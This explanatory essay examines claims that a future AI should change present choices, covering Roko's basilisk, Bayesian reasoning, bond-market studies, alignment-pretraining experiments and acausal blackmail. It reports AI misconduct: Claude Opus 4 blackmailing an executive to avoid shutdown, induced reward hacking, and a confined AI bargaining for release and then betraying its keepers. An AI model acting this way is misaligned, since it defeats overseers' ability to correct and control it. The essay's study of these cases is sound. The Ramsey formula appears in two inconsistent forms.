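# How to judge claims that a future AI should shape what we do now

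## Claims that a future AI should change what you do now

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a future artificial intelligence (AI) might punish people who knew it was possible and did not help bring it about. Roko Mijic published it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. Shapira interviews him about his later views on AI in *Alignment is EASY and Roko's Basilisk is GOOD?!*. The argument is the best-known example of an influence claim, meaning a claim that an AI that does not yet exist gives someone a reason to act differently now. Other influence claims involve rewards, or an AI that predicts or simulates people. Many are ordinary, such as the advice to avoid a career that AI may soon take over. Roko's argument is a good place to start because it raises most of the difficulties found in influence claims.

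### What Roko argued

Roko wrote for a small audience of people who gave money, or felt they should, to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-run prospects. Many of them supported the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed that a safe AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

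Roko supposed that the project succeeds, and then asked what such an AI would do about the past. He wrote that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than all of their disposable income, a passage quoted by both the LessWrong wiki and IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*. The purpose of the punishment would be to make donors who foresee it give more, which makes the good outcome more likely. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile account that quotes the post at some length, explains that more than 150,000 people die every day that the AI does not exist, so an AI that simply adds up benefits and harms could consider the torment of a few donors justified. Roko conceded that this would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian".

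Under this threat, people who ignored existential risk altogether would enjoy the good future, while the least generous half of the donors might find it "a living hell". Worse, giving more out of fear would make a donor a more likely target, because this kind of threat can only work on someone who has thought about it.

Roko suggested that individual donors could escape the threat cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to donate the winnings. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so the buyer would win in some branch and, by Roko's reasoning, would have kept their side of the bargain with the AI. He also concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was "on the side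 of the mob with pitchforks" and asked for a design that could not use "negative incentives" on the people trying to help.

Most retellings of Roko's basilisk reverse the argument, presenting it as a reason to help build the AI. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) is a recent example. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) collects earlier ones from Business Insider and elsewhere, and attributes the error to confusing "P implies Q" with "P; therefore Q". Here P is "we build an AI of this kind" and Q is "it tortures people who held back". Roko held that P leads to Q, and argued against P because he found Q intolerable. The retellings assume P and tell the reader how to escape Q. Most LessWrong commenters instead denied that P leads to Q. Yudkowsky, for example, objected that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what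 they did before. Anyone assessing the argument therefore has to examine whether P leads to Q before asking whether the argument favours helping the AI or stopping it.

### The argument as premises

Roko's post was dense, and its reasoning continued in the comments. Stripped down, the threat to a particular reader rests on five premises:

1. An AI powerful enough to carry out the punishment will exist.
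2. It will care about its own creation, and prefer that it had come sooner.
3. It will know who helped, and who understood what was at stake and held back.
4. It will punish those who held back.
5. Its punishing depends on what you do now: if you help you escape, and if you hold back you do not.

Some of these depend on further, unstated assumptions. RationalWiki points out that a donor may die decades before the AI arrives, so the AI could punish only a reconstruction of them. Building an accurate one would require an enormous amount of information that no longer exists. Even then, the donor would have a selfish reason to worry only if they regarded the copy's pain as their own.

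All five steps have to be true, so the probability of the whole argument is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each step has an 80% probability given the ones before it, the whole argument has about 33%. At 50% each, it has about 3%, and at 10% each, one in 100,000.

Roko's post addressed readers who "only think that the probability of this happening is 1%", and a few months later he described the probability as "more like 1/500 type numbers". (Commenters under Bensinger's essay disagreed about what the 1% measured. It might be the chance that the argument is sound, or the chance of punishment if it is.) Five steps at about 29% each multiply to one in 500. A person could easily reach that total by finding every step unlikely but not absurd, without having evidence for any of them. The total also depends heavily on the guesses,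 since 15% at each step would give about one in 13,000.

### An ordinary claim of the same form

A student is choosing between courses in commercial translation and electrical work. A friend advises against translation because AI may do most of the entry-level work by the time the student graduates. This is also an influence claim, because an AI that does not yet exist, or does not yet do the job well and cheaply enough, gives the student a reason to choose differently now.

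The two cases have almost nothing else in common. The translation system doesn't need to care who built it, know that the student exists, or respond to anything the student does, and it will translate equally well whichever course the student picks. The student's choice is affected by a forecast, much as a forecast of rain affects a decision about a picnic. Roko's AI, by contrast, is supposed to react to what the reader does, because the reader could foresee the reaction.

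People can also check the friend's claim against how well current systems translate, what agencies pay, and how many juniors they hire. If the friend is wrong, the student will see signs of it within a few years and can retrain. Dismissing every argument about future AI as science fiction would mean dismissing this one too, which would be a mistake. The student can accept it without accepting any claims about AIs that punish.

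### Probability, evidence and stakes

The student's problem is simple enough to show the arithmetic that harder cases need.

A prior probability is how likely someone judges a hypothesis to be before counting the evidence in question. Suppose the student puts the chance that AI will take over most entry-level translation at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then the student learns that agencies cut their junior vacancies sharply this year. If AI is on course to take over the work, a cut like that has, say, a 60% chance of happening. If not, agencies might still have cut jobs because of a weak economy, and the chance is 20%. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, here 3. Bayes' rule for revising a probability is to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio:

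1:4 × 3 = 3:4, or a probability of about 43%.

Evidence that is equally probable whether or not a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of that claim. Much of what makes the basilisk vivid is evidence of this sort. Magazines would retell a story about a vengeful AI whether or not such an AI were coming, so the retellings should not make a reader think it more likely. An argument can still properly change someone's mind by showing them a consequence of what they already believed, but its force then depends entirely on its steps, however many people repeat it.

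Textbook examples of Bayes' rule tend to use medical tests, where both inputs are known because researchers have counted the patients. The student's inputs are judgements, so other values are worth trying. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 gives 27%, and a ratio of 6 gives 60%.

Whether that spread matters depends on the stakes, which the student can weigh using expected value, the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Say translation pays $50,000 a year if the trade survives and $20,000 if AI takes most of it, while electrical work pays $40,000 either way. At the original 20%, translation is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.8 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $20,000 = $44,000. At 43%, its expected value falls to about $37,000, and electrical work is better. The two are equal when the probability is one in three, which a likelihood ratio of 2 would produce,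 so the student only needs to judge whether the ratio is above or below 2.

Roko's argument has the same structure with a far larger loss in it, and there one detail of the arithmetic becomes important. What counts in choosing between two acts is the difference between their expected values. For the basilisk, and leaving aside what helping costs, that difference is

(chance of punishment if you hold back − chance of punishment if you help) × how bad the punishment is.

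If the bracket is zero, the severity of the punishment is irrelevant. A one-in-500 chance of torment is dreadful, but it gives you no reason to donate if the chance is the same whether or not you do. This is why the fifth premise matters so much, and why you can't settle the question just by estimating how likely the AI is to exist.

Another problem with Roko's probability of one in 500 is that it doesn't seem to be based on anything observable. The number is well within the range people can reason about, by the standard of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. The post argues that people who have learned to think in numbers handle chances of one in 100 or even one in 10,000 tolerably well, but go wrong at around one in a billion. (Pascal's wager is the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet.)

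### Possible, plausible and supported

Disputes over influence claims often go wrong because one side shows that something could happen and the other takes this to mean that it is likely. It helps to distinguish three grades of claim.

A claim is possible if it contradicts neither logic nor anything well established about the world. This standard is very easy to meet. For example, it is possible that a future AI will punish people for owning cats.

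A claim is plausible if each step also fits what is already known about how such things work. Evidence supports a claim when someone has observed something that would be much more probable if the claim were true than if it were false, which means the likelihood ratio is well over 1.

Commenters under Bensinger's essay argued over the middle grade. One found the basilisk so implausible that they would reject it even if they couldn't find the flaw, as they would a clever proof of God's existence. Another replied that superintelligent AI and radical life extension also sound implausible, as does any really big idea. On this view, plausibility is useful for deciding where to spend effort but "terrible as an epistemological tool", and someone who has taken up a question seriously can no longer rely on plausibility to answer it.

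The second commenter has the stronger argument, though the first is right that time is limited. Nobody can investigate every strange argument, so it is fair to leave one alone if it seems implausible at first, but not to announce on that basis that it is false. Likewise, a claim that survives a first look deserves only further investigation.

By these grades, the advice to the student is supported, at least if the vacancy figures are real. The support for Roko's argument is uneven. Progress in AI is evidence for the first premise, that a very powerful system will exist. But we would see much the same progress whether or not a future system went on to punish people for their donations in 2010, so it is almost no evidence for the premise about punishment. The most common mistake in this subject is to treat evidence for the first premise as evidence for the other four.

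### The order of work

An assessment works best in a fixed order, starting with the easy and decisive checks. Enormous stakes are distracting, so they come late. A person who begins by imagining eternal torture will find it hard to judge calmly whether the mechanism works, and if it doesn't, the torture is irrelevant.

1. Find the route of influence, which is the way the future AI supposedly bears on present choices. It may run through people's beliefs, later treatment, prediction, simulation or backward causation. The student's case runs through beliefs alone.
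2. Check the mechanism. For a threat or a promise this mostly means asking about follow-through: would the AI actually carry it out once the conduct it was meant to affect is past, and could anybody know that in advance?
3. Gather evidence, which means looking for observations that would come out differently if the claim were false.
4. Compare the claim with its rivals. An AI that punishes people who did help is as easy to imagine as Roko's, and a reason to obey one has to outweigh the reason to obey the other.
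5. Deal with the stakes, including the case where a minute probability remains attached to a vast outcome.
6. Set the standard of proof. Changing courses costs the student little and can be undone, while giving away an entire income on the strength of an argument calls for a good deal more.
7. Act on the result, and decide what to tell other people. Some of those who read about Roko's AI in 2010 found the idea deeply distressing.

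## First step: find the route by which the AI is said to act

"The future AI wants you to help" can mean five different things, depending on how an AI that nobody has built could affect people today. Evidence for one meaning is often irrelevant to another, so anyone assessing the claim has to settle its meaning first.

### Five routes

The simplest route is through people's present beliefs. On this reading, "the AI wants you to help" is a figure of speech meaning that many people expect the AI to exist, and that this expectation changes what they do. This can happen even if the AI never exists, just as a false rumour of failure can cause a run on a sound bank. But people must hold the belief and act on it, and researchers can look for evidence of this today in prices, hiring, donations and even the behaviour of AI systems.

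Later treatment means that an AI comes to exist while you are still alive, has some record of what you did, and treats you better or worse because of it. People who are polite to chatbots in case a later system remembers are relying on this route. Here "the AI wants" can be taken literally, but it should be "the AI will want", because the AI doesn't exist yet. Nobody can observe the treatment until it happens, but you can check today whether the records exist and are likely to last, and whether institutions already use software to sort people by their past conduct.

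In a stranger kind of claim, the AI acts through prediction. It adopts a policy because of how it expects people like you to respond, and you respond because you foresee the policy. The word "wants" here describes a policy that nobody has adopted yet. Such a claim gives you a reason to act only if the AI's conduct varies with your choice, which requires accurate prediction by one party or both. The relevant evidence is how well people or programs predict individual choices, especially when the person choosing knows about the prediction.

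If the route is simulation, the AI already exists and you are part of something it is computing. For this to matter, someone has to be running simulations of people like you, simulated people have to have experiences, and the simulator has to care what you do about this particular question. Little that you could see from inside would help you tell whether you are in a simulation, because a good one looks like the original.

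The last route is literal backward causation, in which a future event causes a present one. For example, an AI in 2060 would cause you to help it now. This is possible only if physics permits it and the AI can use it. Experimenters can test for such effects by asking people to guess what a computer will later pick at random. In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students guessed correctly about 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In a repeat published in 2023, more than 2,000 participants guessed at chance level. Even if an AI could cause your decision this way, "the AI wants you to help" would explain why you helped but wouldn't give you a reason to help.

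Roko's argument combines several routes. The AI punishes living donors (later treatment) or reconstructions of dead ones (simulation), and the threat works only if donors foresee it (prediction). Belief alone could explain why some readers in 2010 were so distressed.

### Beliefs about AI in the bond market

Belief is the route with the most evidence, partly because economists can observe how people use their money based on what they expect. Much of this research concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

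*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that a widespread belief in transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are the returns on lending after inflation. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be far richer or dead in twenty years, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay more interest. Share prices are a worse gauge of this belief, because extinction would make shares worthless while rapid growth might raise their value.

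The simplest version of the argument is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

In the equation r = ρ + σg, r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive to enjoy it, and σ measures how willing they are to shift consumption between years. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, close to the rate in rich countries in 2023. Growth of 30% a year, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, gives a real rate of 31%. A risk of extinction also raises the rate, by increasing ρ.

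Inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries provide a test of whether real interest rates follow expected growth. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real rates were 0.2 to 1 point higher, with an average of about half a point. At that average, moving from 1% growth to 30% would add about 15 points, although this stretches the estimate far beyond the data. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so many other factors affect them.

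The extinction half of the argument relies on evidence from individuals who face shorter lives. For example, people who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This is good evidence that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, but it is less direct evidence about what a whole economy would do.

In the 2023 blog post that came before the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin said the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. Halperin inferred that investors did not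 expect 30% growth soon, and added that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in rates.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) instead examined how bond yields move when news about AI arrives. A July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Because many releases fell close together, their regression allows each day's change in yields to reflect several nearby releases. They then repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see how often chance alone would produce changes as large.

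Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether the forecast arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, moved closer (17 releases) or further off (13 releases). The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the 17 releases where the forecast moved closer. Random dates would produce a fall that extreme less than 1% of the time, using a window of 15 trading days on either side and correcting for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on either side the figure is 4%, and a second test that makes weaker assumptions about release dates gives 12%. Investors seem to react to AI news, but how long the reaction lasts is less certain.

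Yields fell, which is puzzling because Chow and colleagues would expect news of faster AI progress to push them up. In the simplest model, the fall means that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or a world without scarcity) by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither is an obvious response to faster progress than expected.

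Other models explain how AI could lower the interest rate on safe bonds. AI might enrich the owners of risky assets while leaving the households that buy safe bonds worse off, or it might improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Caleb Maresca of New York University built a model of unequal investors in which the safe interest rate drops to near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca advises caution about inferring expectations of AI from bond yields.

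If a belief in transformative AI can push real interest rates up or down, ordinary rates are weaker evidence against that belief than Chow and colleagues first suggested. Their argument is stronger for extinction, because expecting it raised real rates in every type of model they surveyed. The market data are fairly good evidence that investors think AI matters, but poor evidence of what they think it will do.

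All of this would be the same if transformative AI turned out to be impossible, including which bonds traders bought and on which days.

### Stories that help to make the AI they describe

Beliefs about future AI can also influence it through training data. Language models learn from text that includes what people write about AI, so a prediction that AIs will turn against people could help produce AIs that do. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system is one that acts against what its developers or users intend.

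An early demonstration came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat for higher scores on tasks but gave no examples of it. The models then cheated more or cheated less, depending on what the documents said.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled study that varied such text from the start of training. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most material about AI and hostile non-human minds removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in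 which an AI faces a serious choice. The AI takes the misaligned option in one model's documents and the aligned option in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. They had written the invented documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios, and held back another 1,503 to see whether any effect would spread. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any further training:

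| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The misaligned examples had little effect. They raised the score from 45% to 51% on the matching scenarios and didn't change it on the others. Choosing at random would score 50%, so neither figure indicates much of a preference. The aligned examples had a large effect on both sets. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as the frightening kind, so the improvement can't be attributed specifically to removing stories about evil machines.

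Before releasing a model, companies put it through post-training, which teaches it to behave as a helpful and safe assistant. After standard post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with aligned examples still did better than the ordinary one, choosing badly 9% of the time compared with 34%. The model trained with misaligned examples now also did better than the ordinary one. However, Tice and colleagues found that some ways of adding misaligned examples later in training caused a lasting increase in bad choices.

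OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up from March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents and another on as many misaligned ones, gave a third neither set, and then trained all three on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems. On the earlier study's scenarios, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, but the gaps were smaller than in that study. In more realistic conversations, and in tasks where the model acts on its own, the choice of documents made no consistent difference. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents, and the researchers had no good explanation.

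Anthropic had more success with encouraging material. It reported in 2026 that stories about AIs behaving admirably improved results on tests very unlike the stories. The company also blames fiction for one of its worst test results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Claude Opus 4 found evidence of an executive's affair in company email and used it to try to avoid being shut down. Anthropic knows its own training data best, but an explanation after the fact is weaker evidence than an experiment that adds or removes the stories.

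The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, has been accused of helping such scenarios come true by publishing them. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it replies that post-training shapes a model far more than web text does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and hardly at all like the Terminator. Even simple post-training removed most of the cheating that Hu and colleagues had induced. The AI Futures Project calls one more story "a drop in the ocean" and adds that developers could leave stories out of the training data if they did turn out to matter.

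The experiments mostly support this reply for frightening stories. The reply fits less well with Tice and colleagues' study, in which aligned examples had a large and lasting effect. However, the AI Futures Project says it would welcome such an effect, because developers could then improve a model by giving it a million stories about well-behaved AIs.

The experiments suggest that a magazine's retelling of Roko's basilisk could, in principle, make a future model very slightly more vengeful, though the retelling is no evidence that a vengeful AI was coming anyway. If that worries you, it makes more sense to write better stories or ask developers to filter out the bad ones than to give the AI your savings, which would not reduce the risk.

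### Hyperstition

The British philosopher Nick Land coined the word "hyperstition" in 1995, from "hyper" and "superstition", for an idea that makes itself real. Land belonged to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed philosophy with fiction. Bitcoin's price is a common example of hyperstition, since it depends largely on enough people believing that others will value the currency. But Land also called hyperstition a "time-travelling device". His essay *Machinic Desire* (1993) had already described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from its enemy's resources.

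Part of this claim is that belief in a future AI can help bring it about, and people can test that. Stories about thinking machines may inspire engineers and investors to build something similar. A historian could ask the founders of AI companies what they had read and when, or look for projects that began without any such influence. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin spoke of people in San Francisco committing tens of billions of dollars to the belief that another industrial revolution is near.

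A belief can also make what it predicts less likely. Fear of an AI may lead people to regulate or abandon it, and if Chow and colleagues are right about interest rates, a general expectation of explosive growth would make data centres more expensive to finance. Whether a belief fulfils itself therefore needs checking case by case.

The remaining claim is that the future AI causes the stories. In one possible history, novelists imagine a machine and engineers later build it. In another, the finished machine acts backward in time to make the novelists imagine it, and engineers build it just the same. Both histories contain the same novels, investments and machine, so any evidence is equally likely in either (a likelihood ratio of 1).

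Backward causation can be tested, as the guessing experiments show. Land's version would become testable if it predicted something that the ordinary history does not, such as a text from 1995 containing exact technical details of a 2026 system that its author could not have known or guessed. Some sympathetic readers treat the time travel as a metaphor for how expectations influence people. On that reading, the claim is about belief and should be judged by the evidence on belief.

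### Using evidence for the wrong route

Hyperstition makes it easy to use good evidence for one route to support another, which is the error this first step is meant to catch. For example, someone might correctly observe that the prospect of superintelligent AI is already moving money, and conclude that the AI itself is already acting. Someone else might read that models absorb what people write about AI, and conclude that a future AI will punish them for a rude blog post. The experiments show that large quantities of text can shift a model's behaviour, but not that a model will identify one author years later, hold the post against them and have the power to act on it.

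A quick check is to ask whether the evidence would be any different if nobody ever built the AI. Bond yields would have moved just as they did, and Tice and colleagues would have got the same percentages from their small models. You can learn a good deal from such evidence about people's expectations and how training works, but it gives a donor no reason to think that an AI will punish anyone, has predicted the donor's choice, is simulating them or is affecting the present from the future.

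## Checking a threat or promise that rests on prediction

An AI that doesn't exist yet can't announce a threat, so Roko's argument relies on acausal influence. This is a supposed link between two agents' choices that rests on prediction or similar reasoning, without either choice causing the other. Philosophers took this idea seriously long before 2010, largely because of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

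### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly accurate predictor has already guessed what you will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that you would leave the clear box behind. You know all of this except the guess.

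*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts two arguments from Nozick that both seem valid. If you take only the opaque box, the predictor has very probably foreseen it, so you will very probably be rich. But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more. Nozick found that almost everyone thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly on which answer was right. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, cited in the LessWrong post *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, the most popular answer was to take both boxes, chosen by about 39%.

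How accurate does the predictor have to be for the first line of reasoning to favour one box? Let p be the chance that the prediction is right, whichever choice you make. If you treat your own choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box, the expected values are:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value when 2p × $1,000,000 is more than $1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy, p, must be above 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough because the prize is a thousand times the sum you give up. At 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth $11,000.

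With a smaller prize, the predictor has to be much better. If the opaque box might hold $1,001 instead of $1,000,000, then by the same calculation, taking one box has the higher expected payoff only when p is above about 0.9995.

### What the decision theories advise

Causal decision theory compares acts by what they cause. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box, so the theory advises taking both boxes.

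Evidential decision theory compares acts by how well things would probably turn out, given that you had done them. People who take one box usually find a million dollars and people who take both usually don't, so taking one is the better choice under this theory.

Taking one box is also the right choice under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the reason is different. The theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure. An accurate predictor must have worked out what your procedure would produce, so the procedure has in effect run twice, once in the prediction and once in you. The right choice is therefore the output that gives the best result when both runs produce it. Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's earlier version of the same idea.

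Evidential and functional decision theory come apart in the smoking lesion problem. In the imaginary world of this problem, smoking is harmless, but one gene makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. You would enjoy smoking. A simple evidential reasoner abstains, because smoking would be evidence of having the gene. A causal reasoner smokes, because abstaining can't remove the gene. A functional reasoner smokes too, because the gene doesn't contain a copy of their reasoning. (Some defenders of evidential decision theory say that a more careful version of it also permits smoking.)

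These theories matter for AI because programs, unlike people, can have exact copies. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other copy does, so a program that follows causal decision theory defects, and two copies of it get $1 each. Copies that follow evidential or functional decision theory take into account that they will make the same choice, so they cooperate and get $10 each, even if they run in different centuries and can't communicate. Acausal trade is cooperation of this kind, in which each side benefits the other because it expects its own choice to match or depend on the other's.

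A functional reasoner gives up a gain only when the other side's conduct depends on the reasoner's, not out of generosity. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, a functional reasoner defects, because the rock will "cooperate" regardless. If someone fills the opaque box in Newcomb's problem without making any prediction, a functional reasoner takes both boxes.

### Alice and Bob

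The usual illustration of acausal blackmail on LessWrong involves Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that she knows for certain will run later. Alice has Bob's complete source code, which shows that Bob will do things she likes if she left it a large sum of money, and things she hates if she didn't. She reads the code and leaves the money, so Bob seems to have blackmailed her before it existed.

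Whether the threat works depends on how Bob reasons. Suppose Bob follows causal decision theory. By the time Bob runs, Alice has either paid or not, and hurting her would use up resources without changing that. So Bob wouldn't hurt her, and Alice, who can see this in Bob's code, keeps her money.

A Bob that follows functional decision theory might reason differently. When Alice works through the code, she is carrying out Bob's decision procedure in her head. She will pay if she finds that its output is "punish Alice for not paying", and keep the money if the output is "don't bother". Bob therefore seems to gain from being a program that punishes, even though the punishment would come too late to change anything.

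Alice doesn't need an unusual decision theory to fear Bob's threat. Bob acts after she does, and how he treats her depends on whether she paid, so even a causal reasoner would pay if the threat were certain and bad enough. The unusual theory explains why Bob would carry out the threat. In the case of the basilisk, people's safety therefore depends less on their own views about decision theory than on how the AI would decide, though they often assume that rejecting functional decision theory makes them safe.

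For a real person to be in Alice's position, four things would have to be true:

1. The AI can predict how you respond to threats. A record of whether you helped is not enough, because the AI also has to know whether a threat could have changed your mind.
2. You can model the AI well enough to tell whether it would punish you.
3. It follows through on the punishment.
4. Its follow-through depends on what you actually choose.

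The story of Alice and Bob assumes all four. Anyone who claims that a future AI is making a similar threat has to give reasons to believe each one.

### Testing whether compliance pays

The fourth condition is the easiest to put into numbers. With the cost of helping added, the earlier formula for the basilisk becomes a test for any threat. Complying is worth it only if

harm × (chance of punishment if you refuse − chance of punishment if you comply) > cost of complying.

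Suppose that complying would cost you $5,000 and that the punishment would be as bad as losing $10 million.

| Chance if you refuse | Chance if you comply | Average harm avoided by complying | Worth $5,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10% | 0.10% | $0 | No |
| 10% | 10% | $0 | No |
| 0.10% | 0.06% | $4,000 | No |
| 0.10% | 0.04% | $6,000 | Yes |
| 0.10% | 0.20% | −$10,000 | No |

In the second row, you face a one-in-ten chance of disaster, a hundred times the chance in the first row, but you still have no reason to pay because paying doesn't change that chance. A much worse punishment would make paying worthwhile only in the third row, where paying slightly reduces the chance of disaster.

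The two chances could be equal if the AI never punishes anyone, harms everyone alike, has no reliable record of who helped, or judges people by something they can't change, such as where they were born. The last row covers an AI that is more likely to punish helpers than non-helpers, perhaps because it objects to how they built it.

For a promise, the value of the reward replaces the harm, and the bracket becomes the chance of getting the reward if you comply minus the chance if you refuse. Newcomb's problem is a promise of this sort. With a 99% accurate predictor, an evidential reasoner puts the difference at 98 percentage points, which is worth $980,000 when the reward is $1 million. The cost of complying is the $1,000 left in the clear box. A causal reasoner thinks the difference is zero, since the choice can't affect what is in the opaque box.

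In the basilisk case, both would accept the formula because the punishment comes after the choice. They would still have to work out the two chances, which depend mainly on whether the AI would follow through.

### Why follow-through is doubtful

Yudkowsky's objection that an AI gains nothing by punishing people for the past is sound if the AI considers only what its actions would cause. But in a 2014 Reddit discussion, he did not treat the objection as decisive. Anyone who thinks two copies of a program should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma accepts that an act can be worthwhile without causing its benefit, and the same reasoning might justify carrying out a threat.

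Even for an AI that reasons this way, however, bluffing is better. The AI would like you to believe the threat, help, and then never cost it anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, this corresponds to defecting while the other player cooperates. Following through makes sense for the AI only if it would lose your help by bluffing, so the AI faces a test much like yours:

value of your help × (chance you help if it would really punish − chance you help if it is bluffing) > cost of punishing.

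Alice makes this difference large because she can read the code and tell a real threat from a bluff, which ordinary people can't do. Suppose 3% of donors who hear Roko's argument are frightened enough to give more. They hear the same argument and feel the same fear whether the eventual AI is a punisher or a bluffer, so 3% give more in both cases and the difference is zero. An AI that uses its resources well therefore has no reason to punish anyone.

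Yudkowsky concluded that nobody on Earth knows enough about a future AI to be blackmailed in this way, even if they wanted to be. People also have little reason to acquire that knowledge. Two AIs might go to great lengths to understand each other if cooperating would benefit both, but a potential victim who tried to understand the blackmailer would only give it a reason to carry out the threat.

Soares made a related point about promises. In his example, you have locked up an AI that cares only about making paperclips, and it offers you half the universe if you let it out. You can't fully understand its workings, but you guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word. That gives you a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than your alternatives, so you release it. But you would have released a treacherous AI on the same guess. The AI therefore loses nothing by betraying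 you and ends up with twice as many paperclips, so it should betray you. Your 50% reflected your own ignorance, and your decision did not depend on what the AI would really do.

To make the bargain work, you would have to distinguish AIs that keep promises from AIs that only appear to. Soares suspects that anyone who understood AIs that well could build one that treats people well without any bargain.

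Yudkowsky's remaining objection, made in a reply to Roko's original post, is that potential victims should ignore all acausal blackmail, while accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides. If the AI can predict you well enough to make threatening you worthwhile, it can also predict that you will ignore the threat, so it gains nothing by making one. If it can't predict you that well, the first condition fails.

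This advice is good, but it doesn't prove that the threat can't work. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2010 that nobody had a formal version of the argument. A determined AI might adopt a policy of punishing refusers regardless, hoping that people who foresee the policy will give in. The outcome then depends on which side's policy responds to the other's, and the decision theories don't settle that in general. This is less of a problem for the basilisk, because a person who can't see whether the AI has adopted such a policy can't respond to it.

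People who thought about the basilisk before committing to refuse can still refuse, though some worry that they have missed their chance. An AI's incentive would come from people paying, and someone who has worried about the argument for years can still decline to pay. Going over the same verbal argument repeatedly also teaches a donor nothing new about an AI that nobody has designed, whereas Alice could learn what Bob will do by reading his code.

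These objections don't cover the possibility that an AI might punish people to make others fear it. Governments and criminal gangs carry out threats partly to make the next threat believable. The same motive could explain why an AI would punish people who defied it after it came to exist. It is a weaker explanation for punishing people who ignored a threat the AI never made. An AI powerful enough to reconstruct the dead would also have little need for a frightening reputation.

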